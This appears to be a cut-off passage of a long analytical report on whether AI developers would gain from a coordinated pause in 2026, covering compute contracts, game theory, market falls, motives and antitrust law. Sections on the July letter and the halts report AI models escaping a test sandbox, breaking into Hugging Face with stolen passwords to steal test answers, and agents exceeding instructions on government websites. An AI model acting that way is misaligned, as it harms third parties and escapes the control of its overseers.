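The rows may overlap, since the SpaceX contract may be among those with exit rights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the contract's terms and reports that SpaceX can leave on the same notice. On these figures, Anthropic has no clear way out of about three-quarters of what it has promised to pay.

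A developer could still save money by moving its research chips to other work. Anthropic's short-term compute costs significantly more than the capacity it has booked years ahead. In the first half of 2026, its research used an average of about $4.9 billion of compute a quarter. If a halt had freed that much capacity for customers in the third quarter, Anthropic might have avoided the $5.0 billion of short-term rentals without breaking any long-term contracts, and turned its operating loss into a profit of more than $4 billion.

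That saving will shrink. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure, which will lower its costs in normal times but leave it less to cancel in a pause.

OpenAI's savings can only be estimated roughly. Suppose that research computing makes up 60 percent of its adjusted costs, or $12.5 billion a quarter, and that it could cancel 25 percent of this immediately, as Anthropic's contracts suggest. A pause would then save about $3.1 billion a quarter, less than a third of OpenAI's loss. If it could cancel all its research computing, the saving would cover the entire loss. Both percentages are assumptions, but they show that a pause would save OpenAI much more if it came with relief from contracts. Some of that relief would transfer the loss to suppliers. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close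 to half went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

The naval powers had more freedom than AI companies do. Their governments owned the unfinished ships and could decide to scrap them, and the treaty then protected each power from rivals that might otherwise have kept building. An AI company cannot release itself from its contracts, but a government that imposed a pause might be able to release it.

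### The case that every developer would save

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* makes the fullest case that a negotiated pause would benefit AI developers financially. It proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers anyone may build. The essay reasons that AI models can already do far more than most businesses have learned to use, and that these businesses will need years to catch up. Each further improvement therefore earns a developer less, while the capital expenditure behind it keeps growing. The essay argues that if all developers slow down together, "revenue catches up to capability and capex intensity comes down."

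If OpenAI's costs had stayed at $20.9 billion a quarter, for example, its revenue would have had to slightly more than double for it to break even. That would take five quarters at the second quarter's growth rate of 18 percent, or two at the third quarter's rate of nearly 50 percent, so a pause of little more than a year might be long enough for the company to break even.

The calculation has two weak points. Costs would not stay level, because serving more customers takes more computing. A limit on new data centers would also restrict capacity for serving customers as well as for training. Developers would have to take chips from research to handle new business, so the essay's proposal would work best if they also cut research.

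MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect local politics to produce much the same result without a treaty. In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. By one estimate, 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause on building. They quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash might save the AI companies "from themselves" by preventing a glut. As computing for training becomes scarcer and more expensive, they argue, each developer has less reason to fear that a rival will take the lead by outspending it. Developers can then all spend less on training and more on serving customers, "which is where the revenue is".

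### Would customers keep paying for the same models?

Both versions of the argument depend on developers being able to keep selling existing models. MacCarthy and Klaus have some evidence that they can. Spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, leveled off at about 11 percent of the revenue from the company's tools, so most customers seem content with something cheaper. MacCarthy and Klaus believe existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses.

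OpenAI's recent results suggest the opposite. Its revenue grew much faster in the third quarter than in the second, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes this partly to demand for its more recent models. Anthropic also credits new models and products for its growth. Neither case isolates the effect of new models. OpenAI also cut its prices sharply and put more effort into AI agents at the same time, which might have attracted some of its new business customers. But the results suggest that customers choose between developers partly by who has the newest model. That would matter less in a pause that binds every developer, because none of them would have a newer one.

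Businesses may not be ready to buy much more AI even without a pause. Goldman Sachs has barred employees who are not engineers from using advanced AI tools, citing risk, expense and productivity. The Bank of England estimates that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024. If companies are slow to find uses for AI, a pause would give them time, which is the hope expressed in Continuations. But they may also have tried the current models and not want to pay for more of them.

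Nearly four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services that customers pay for as they use them, and many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, according to Kahn, and its own commitments are more than eighty times that amount.

Many of those customers could turn to open-weight models. A business that uses one pays only for computing. MacCarthy and Klaus say companies are already moving work to these models to control costs, and Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones. A frontier developer can charge more than the cost of computing only while its models are noticeably better than the open-weight ones. If a pause did not bind the makers of open-weight models, they could catch up and drive down prices.

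A pause that did bind followers would protect the frontier developers for longer, but not completely. Under a compute cap, for example, a follower could keep training until it reached the cap, while the leader stood still. Better methods would also spread, since researchers publish papers and change jobs. Prices are already under pressure. Lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

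### What investors have paid for

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*), about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Suppose a mature Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors valued it at 20 times that profit. To be worth $1.5 trillion, it would need $300 billion in annual revenue, more than four times its third-quarter pace.

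Anthropic could reach that figure without better models if enough new customers took up the existing ones, but a pause would give investors a reason to doubt that this would happen. They could have the same doubt about OpenAI, which was worth $852 billion in March 2026, according to anintent, citing TechCrunch. A 10 percent fall in that valuation would cost its shareholders about $85 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's total adjusted costs for a year at the third-quarter rate.

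Falling valuations would also matter to the companies themselves, because they use investors' money to cover their losses and commitments. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its listing, the largest on record (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), on top of the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September. It could therefore survive a pause of a year or two. OpenAI loses much more on each dollar of sales and would be more likely to need new money during a pause, when investors would be least sure of its growth.

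### The suppliers

Most of what a pause saved developers would be lost sales for their suppliers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has the most to lose. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. That is over four times the combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

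Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly opposed a slowdown. In September 2026 he and Amodei of Anthropic spoke on the same day at a conference in San Francisco. Amodei repeated his call for slower development, and Huang advised companies to "run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes the Guardian. Huang said new rules were unnecessary because a developer could hold back a product until it knew the product was safe. He did not account for the collective action problem, in which a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors that don't. President Trump, who had telephoned Huang on stage the day before, said that a slowdown would only help China.

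Nvidia is in roughly the same position as the American shipbuilders in 1927, when three of them paid a publicist to attend the Geneva naval talks. But Nvidia is much richer relative to its customers than the shipbuilders were, and the president listens to it.

Cloud companies have less reason than Nvidia to object to a pause. Nvidia depends on selling new chips, whereas take-or-pay contracts oblige developers to keep paying cloud companies during a pause, at least until the developers run out of money. Some cloud companies also develop models and would save on their own research. This may partly explain why Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could tell his staff that companies must take time to make AI safe. Smaller cloud companies that borrowed heavily to build data centers are in a weaker position, because they need both the existing payments and a steady supply of new customers.

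The effects would reach well beyond these companies. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI. A European Central Bank review cited by Croucher found that most of the largest American cloud companies were spending more cash in 2026 than their businesses generated and borrowing the difference. The review also cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion on long-lived assets by 2030. Continuations accepts that a slowdown would probably lower share prices but argues that a controlled fall now would be better than a worse one later, after the industry has borrowed more.

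### The market fall of November 2026

Share prices fell anyway. On October 30, the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, lost more than 3.5 percent, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). A further fall after the November 3 midterm elections brought the losses to about $3 trillion. In the week ending November 20, the Nasdaq dropped 10 percent, its worst week since March 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading that week and fell more than 8 percent on their second.

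Commentators disagree about why. Trump blamed the Democrats, who had won both chambers of Congress and promised stricter rules for AI and fewer data centers. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history and blame overinvestment. They point out that AI shares were already falling in October, after the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 17 percent that month.

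NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) adds two causes. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time in more than three years, which made borrowing for data centers more expensive. Huang had also resigned from Nvidia on November 12 over a suspected affair with a woman believed to have spied for China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, and the company's shares rose sharply. Croucher thinks one company's crisis cannot explain such a broad fall, and sees the fall as a judgment on how companies had financed AI rather than on the technology.

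The October falls are good evidence that investors were worried about spending before the election result, but politics may still have contributed, because they could see the result coming. Rising interest rates also fit the timing and would have made the same spending look less affordable. The Nvidia scandal came too late to have started the fall. Doubts about spending remained on December 4, when Nvidia lost another 7.36 percent, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

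The savings argument depends partly on what caused the fall. If investors mainly feared overspending, an agreement to spend less might reassure developers' shareholders, though not Nvidia's. If they mainly feared regulation, they would probably see a pause as more bad news. The fall also gave developers a reason to cut spending without any agreement, because money had become harder to raise.

### A worked example

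A hypothetical example shows why two developers might fail to pause even when both would gain. Each has a gross profit of 10 (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) and spends 8 on the race for better models. Each would still owe 5 of that 8 during a pause, so pausing would save it 3.

If both race, each earns 10 − 8 = 2. If both pause, each earns 10 − 5 = 5. If only one pauses and loses business worth *s* to the other, the racing developer earns 2 + *s* and the paused one earns 5 − *s*. With *s* at 4, the racing developer earns 6 and the paused one earns 1.

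| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 6 |
| **A races** | A earns 6, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by racing. If B pauses, A earns 6 by racing and 5 by pausing, and if B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *s* is greater than the 3 that a developer saves by pausing. If *s* were less than 3, each would do better to pause even if the other raced, and they would not need an agreement.

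The sums are close to real ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion of revenue left after paying for the computing that served its customers, and it spent $9.7 billion of this, about 70%, on research computing. The size of *s* is harder to estimate. Customers can switch easily, which suggests that *s* is large, but the use of cheaper models is growing, which suggests that a small improvement would not win many customers over.

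A penalty for racing can solve the problem if it is greater than *s* − 3. With *s* at 4, each developer would pause if the penalty were more than 1. If a developer expected to be caught only one time in four, the penalty would have to be more than 4, so better verification allows smaller penalties.

Larger fixed contracts make an agreement harder to keep and less valuable. In the next table, *s* stays at 4 and only the amount each developer would owe during a pause changes.

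| Owed during a pause | Saved by pausing | Each earns if both pause | Penalty needed to stop racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | None |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | More than 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | More than 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | More than 4 |

Developers in the last row gain nothing from a pause, so they have no financial reason to sign. Each long-term contract moves a developer further down the table. The companies that buy the most capacity in advance therefore have the least to save, at least until the contracts expire or they find other uses for the chips.

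The example assumes that the racer gains exactly what its rival loses, which may not be true. A racer might have to cut its prices to win customers, and so gain only 2 while the paused developer lost 4. Racing alone would then earn it 4, less than the 5 it would get if both paused. Pausing alone would still earn only 1, less than the 2 it would get if both raced. Each developer would then need only assurance that the other had paused, and inspection might be enough.

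Real developers would also look beyond a single period. A racer might keep the customers it won for years, or use better models to speed up its research and extend its lead. Both would increase *s*. The prospect of a rival resuming the race in response would reduce *s*. There are also more than two developers, and competition law may prevent companies from agreeing among themselves to pause.

### Battleships earned nothing

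The main difference from the naval case is that a pause might reduce developers' sales, whereas treasuries gave up no sales when they stopped building battleships. The example leaves each developer's gross profit at 10 when both pause, but it could fall if customers switched to open-weight models or decided not to expand their use of AI. If it fell by 3, each developer would be left with 2 after a joint pause, the same as it earned by racing.

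Revenue would also make a pause easier to survive. A developer could keep selling its existing models, whereas a navy had to pay for crews, fuel and repairs on the ships it kept. For a company like Anthropic, whose research costs far more than serving its customers, a pause could be very profitable as long as those customers stayed.

Unlike a government building battleships, an AI developer can also hope to earn enough from what it builds to cover the cost of competing. Anthropic already makes a profit on an adjusted basis while spending heavily on new models. If its revenue keeps growing faster than its costs, it will need a pause less and less to balance its books. OpenAI has a stronger financial reason to want a pause, but it also depends more on investors who expect it to keep growing.

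## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow down, and the question of motive

On the financial accounts alone, OpenAI had the most to gain from a pause, but Anthropic was the first of the two to raise the idea in 2026. On June 4 it published *When AI Builds Itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems. Anthropic argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Scientific American reported.

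Anthropic asked for a way to pause, rather than for a pause itself. It wanted developers to be able to confirm that their rivals around the world had slowed down, so that nobody could use the agreement "to jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. It did not offer to stop alone, since that might only let the least cautious developers catch up. On June 9, five days after the paper, it released two new frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

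OpenAI had taken a different view in a policy paper published shortly before Anthropic's. The company argued that elected governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide how fast AI develops.

### The July letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen passwords and other methods to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and steal the test answers.

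On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

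The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

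### OpenAI's first halt

OpenAI was the first of the companies to pause any of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, safety tests, other research and product work continued.

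The halt was partly a response to the break-in and partly a response to concerns about Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had committed in that policy to pausing development at that level, so it was partly keeping an earlier promise.

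A few days before OpenAI announced its halt, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its 186-page risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released Astra, the model it had held back, to the public within about three weeks of announcing the halt.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because he thought AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of AI agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

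His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

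Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, regardless of what others did. The other two steps, which would actually slow AI development, depended on rivals and governments.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Brewster (2026) quotes both replies in *'Dario is right'*. According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman later backed independent auditors and shared standards, but added that pacing did not mean ending innovation and warned against concentrating AI in a few hands. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four leading laboratories that endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The fourth was evidently Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already called for a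 body to review models before their release.

### OpenAI's second halt and Anthropic's delay

Two weeks later, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites over the summer. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. The halt lasted at most four weeks. On October 23 OpenAI announced that it had tightened security, cut the models off from the internet and resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*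 (2026).

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November until January, a wait of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a federal law to slow the whole industry. Constantin (2026) lists Anthropic's other changes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research on more capable ones.

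| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, autumn | Anthropic, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Agents exceeding their instructions on the internet | No incident, by Anthropic's account |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training of the latest models | Pretraining of the next generation |
| How long | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Up to four weeks | At least six weeks |
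| Condition for resuming | Better isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Confidence in additional safeguards | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

Under all three conditions, the company that wants to resume makes the decision. OpenAI's two halts together lasted about as long as Anthropic's delay, though they stopped different kinds of work.

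Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during the delay and using them for research. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old speed. In a television interview quoted by Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Amodei compared the industry to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, and suggested 90, which is still faster than before.

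The 14-day wait would delay research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20 percent faster, they would lose 2.8 days' work at their current pace. For the proposed law, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). On the same assumption, researchers would lose 12 to 18 days' work. The loss grows as models become more useful in research, so even a short wait could eventually matter.

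News coverage over the next few days reported no matching delay by a rival. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied with their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new level of capability. They pointed to perplexity, a score closely related to pretraining loss, as a way to measure progress. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of proposing no limits. That is a little harsh, since a perplexity limit with a specific number would be a real limit.

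### How investors took the delay

Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days when Amodei announced the delay. They opened about 7 percent higher and closed at $106.45, up 15.9 percent. Stan reported that the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, when the shares closed at just over $97. That implies about 18 billion shares, so the 15.9 percent rise added roughly $260 billion to the company's value.

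Anthropic's share price began to recover before the delay was announced, so its rise is weak evidence that the delay was good for business. The shares had fallen as low as $73.85 the week before, well below the $83 at which Anthropic sold them, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By the Friday before the announcement, they had risen 24 percent from that low, to about $92. Rumors also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to use AI to defeat encryption, which might have impressed investors as well as alarmed them.

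Still, the rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a large sacrifice. If they had expected Anthropic to lose many customers, the shares would probably have fallen or risen less. Perhaps they reasoned that customers would not have had the next model for months anyway. They may also have thought that Amodei's proposed law would hold back rivals. We cannot tell from the share price which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence about a longer pause, which would put far more revenue at risk.

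### The charges against the companies

One charge concerns timing, since Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares on June 1, three days before it published its paper. A week before the filing, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Analysts at Fudan University argue that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic's valuation, and that evidence that AI is speeding up the company's research is also evidence of its technical lead. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the June paper was "a genuine call to slow down". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called it a "bait and switch", arguing that coding tools that work faster under human supervision are not AI systems that improve themselves.

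The timing suggests a financial motive, but only weakly. Anthropic raised money in May, filed in June and listed in November, so almost anything it published in those months would have been close to a share sale. The delay came after the company had sold its shares, too late to raise the price it received. Founders and employees who still held shares could gain if the price rose later, but they could gain in the same way from any announcement that investors liked.

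Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its position. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether the company hoped to freeze the competition while it was ahead or to slow its rivals to gain time. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. Altman described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" months before he joined its call to slow frontier AI development.

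Critics also say the calls to slow down are not backed by action. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the July signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts.

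People who fear AI more than Sacks does have been just as critical of Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the company in September, wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. A few days later, on the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. These critics accuse the company of taking the danger too lightly, whereas Marcus and Sacks think it exaggerates the danger.

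### The replies

The companies can explain why they changed their minds in 2026. Anthropic's critics point out that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He writes that a slowdown made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from studying them, whereas by 2026 they could. OpenAI changed its position after a break-in by its own models, an event that should change a worried company's mind. But a company that merely needed to repair its reputation might have said the same things.

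Employees' statements are harder to explain as corporate strategy. At Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed the July letter on the day that his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Coxon gave up his job. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's criticism and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Many employees of these companies own shares and so have a financial interest, but statements like these would be an unlikely way to raise the share price.

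Employees' fears about AI can also give a company a commercial reason to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people. Amodei describes a similar effect at Anthropic, where he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to join. Slowing down to keep staff serves a company's own interest, but only because the staff believe the danger is real.

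Both companies also point to sacrifices they have made. OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent of the computing it used to run the models being watched. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is trivial for a company losing more than $10 billion a quarter, so OpenAI's main sacrifice must have been time.

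Amodei maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought right. For example, it refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, and told a court that the government's response would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. That shows Anthropic will accept financial losses for a principle, though not necessarily for slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capability makes others race on both.

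### Telling the motives apart

An action is useful evidence of motive only if a worried company would be much more likely to take it than a calculating one. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either. If a worried company would call for a coordinated slowdown 90 percent of the time and a calculating one 60 percent, hearing the call raises the chance that the company is worried only from 50 to 60 percent. If a worried company would take some costly action 40 percent of the time and a calculating one 5 percent, seeing that action raises the chance from 50 to 89 percent, while not seeing it lowers the chance only to 39 percent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why statements alone are weak evidence of motive.

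A company that believes its own warnings might still keep going because it expects a less careful rival to take its place. Failing to stop is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, although Sinofsky's remark assumes that a sincere company would stop. Stopping alone would be stronger evidence of good faith, provided the company lost something by stopping and nobody had forced it to.

OpenAI has stopped twice without waiting for anyone, which is some evidence of sincerity. But each halt followed an embarrassing failure by its own agents, and its safety policy required a pause at Astra's level of ability. A company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, so it is somewhat better evidence of sincerity. Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a delay that actually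 set it back six weeks would remove half of that lead.

Anthropic may not have lost six weeks. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the LessWrong user Archimedes suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining one generation and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another user replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. Anthropic's outside evaluators could settle this by comparing its earlier training schedule with a record of how it used its chips from November to January.

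Google DeepMind and xAI backed a slower pace in September, but neither has a comparable delay on record. This is only mild evidence against them, for the reason just given. Zuckerberg never promised to slow down, so Meta has no promise to break. The weeks in June when customers had no access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't count in Anthropic's favor, because it withdrew the models in response to a government order.

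**Accepting outside auditors.** A company that planned to break an agreement in secret would not want inspectors. Anthropic promised to admit them before its rivals had agreed to do so, and it let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace helped the company's safety critics, but it was also good news for investors, so publishing it was not purely a sacrifice. The stronger evidence of good faith is that Anthropic gave outsiders enough access to catch it if it broke its word.

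Altman also supports independent auditors, and the White House Accord has since asked for similar steps across the industry, so a voluntary promise to admit auditors now distinguishes companies less than it did in September. Their actions on mandatory audits are more revealing, because a company cannot withdraw from a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. If Bores is right about the state bills, OpenAI's lobbying counts against it. Amodei's proposed law would make both testing and embedded evaluators compulsory. For Google, Meta and xAI, too, records on state bills would be better evidence than anything their chief executives posted in September.

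In 1921 Hughes offered to scrap thirty American ships, more than he asked of any other country. A company with a similar purpose would propose a limit that restricted it more than its rivals. Amodei's waiting period comes fairly close. It would apply when a significantly more powerful model was ready to help build the next one, so it would most affect the leader and companies that rely heavily on AI for their research. Anthropic fits both descriptions, or nearly does, and it recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Followers could go on using their weaker models while Anthropic waited, so the plan would be a poor way to freeze its lead.

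Amodei also writes that obeying the new law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that wanted rules mainly for its own protection would probably ask for the opposite. But he also wants to keep American export controls, which restrict Chinese developers and cost Anthropic little, and Anthropic is trying a waiting period of only 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the length he proposes for everyone.

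OpenAI's proposal is harder to judge because it doesn't specify a number. A limit on perplexity would first restrict the developer with the best score. Naming a figure that OpenAI's own next model would exceed would be good evidence of sincerity. A figure far beyond anyone's current models would restrict nobody for some time, and one that only a rival was about to reach would look like an attempt to catch up. Hassabis's review body would affect all developers that release new models, though large companies could more easily afford the paperwork. Musk endorsed slowing down in a three-word reply, but the reply didn't back any limit. He also signed the 2023 letter and has kept building frontier models since.

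Saving money is the motive that fits the record worst, though it is the one the naval comparison suggests. Harding openly gave cost as a reason to disarm, but the developers do not give it as a reason to slow down. If they are hiding this motive, they should still be asking for the agreement that would save them the most, which is a halt to both research and training, with relief from their computing contracts. Amodei explicitly rejects a halt, and Altman says that pacing does not mean stopping. Both want developers to spend more on safety research and monitoring. Anthropic's six weeks save it little, because it still has to pay for most of its chips and staff.

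OpenAI would be the company most likely to seek a pause for financial reasons, but in early June it wanted to leave the pace of development to governments. It began to favor pacing only after the break-in. Anthropic, which was close to breaking even, was the first to push for pacing and pushed hardest. A wish to keep its lead, a wish to look responsible to customers and recruits, or fear of what it was building would explain that better than a shortage of money.

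## Whether rival companies may lawfully agree to pause

The Washington treaty broke no competition law because its signatories were governments. If American shipyards had agreed among themselves to stop building battleships, prosecutors could have treated them as a cartel under the Sherman Act of 1890. AI developers are companies, so the same law applies to any pause they arrange with one another, even one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

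### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint ...". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Executives can go to prison for such agreements, and customers who sue can recover three times what they lost.

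Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright. The case concerned a plan by the NCAA, which runs American college sports, that restricted how many football games colleges could sell to television. The Court still weighed the plan's effects, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, but it struck the plan down. Developers would struggle to use the same argument, since each can build a model without its rivals' cooperation.

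In an older case with closer facts, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt, so no court ruled on whether an agreement to slow research was illegal, but the government plainly thought it could be. The carmakers were accused of delaying something that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would say they were delaying something dangerous.

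### Safety as a defense

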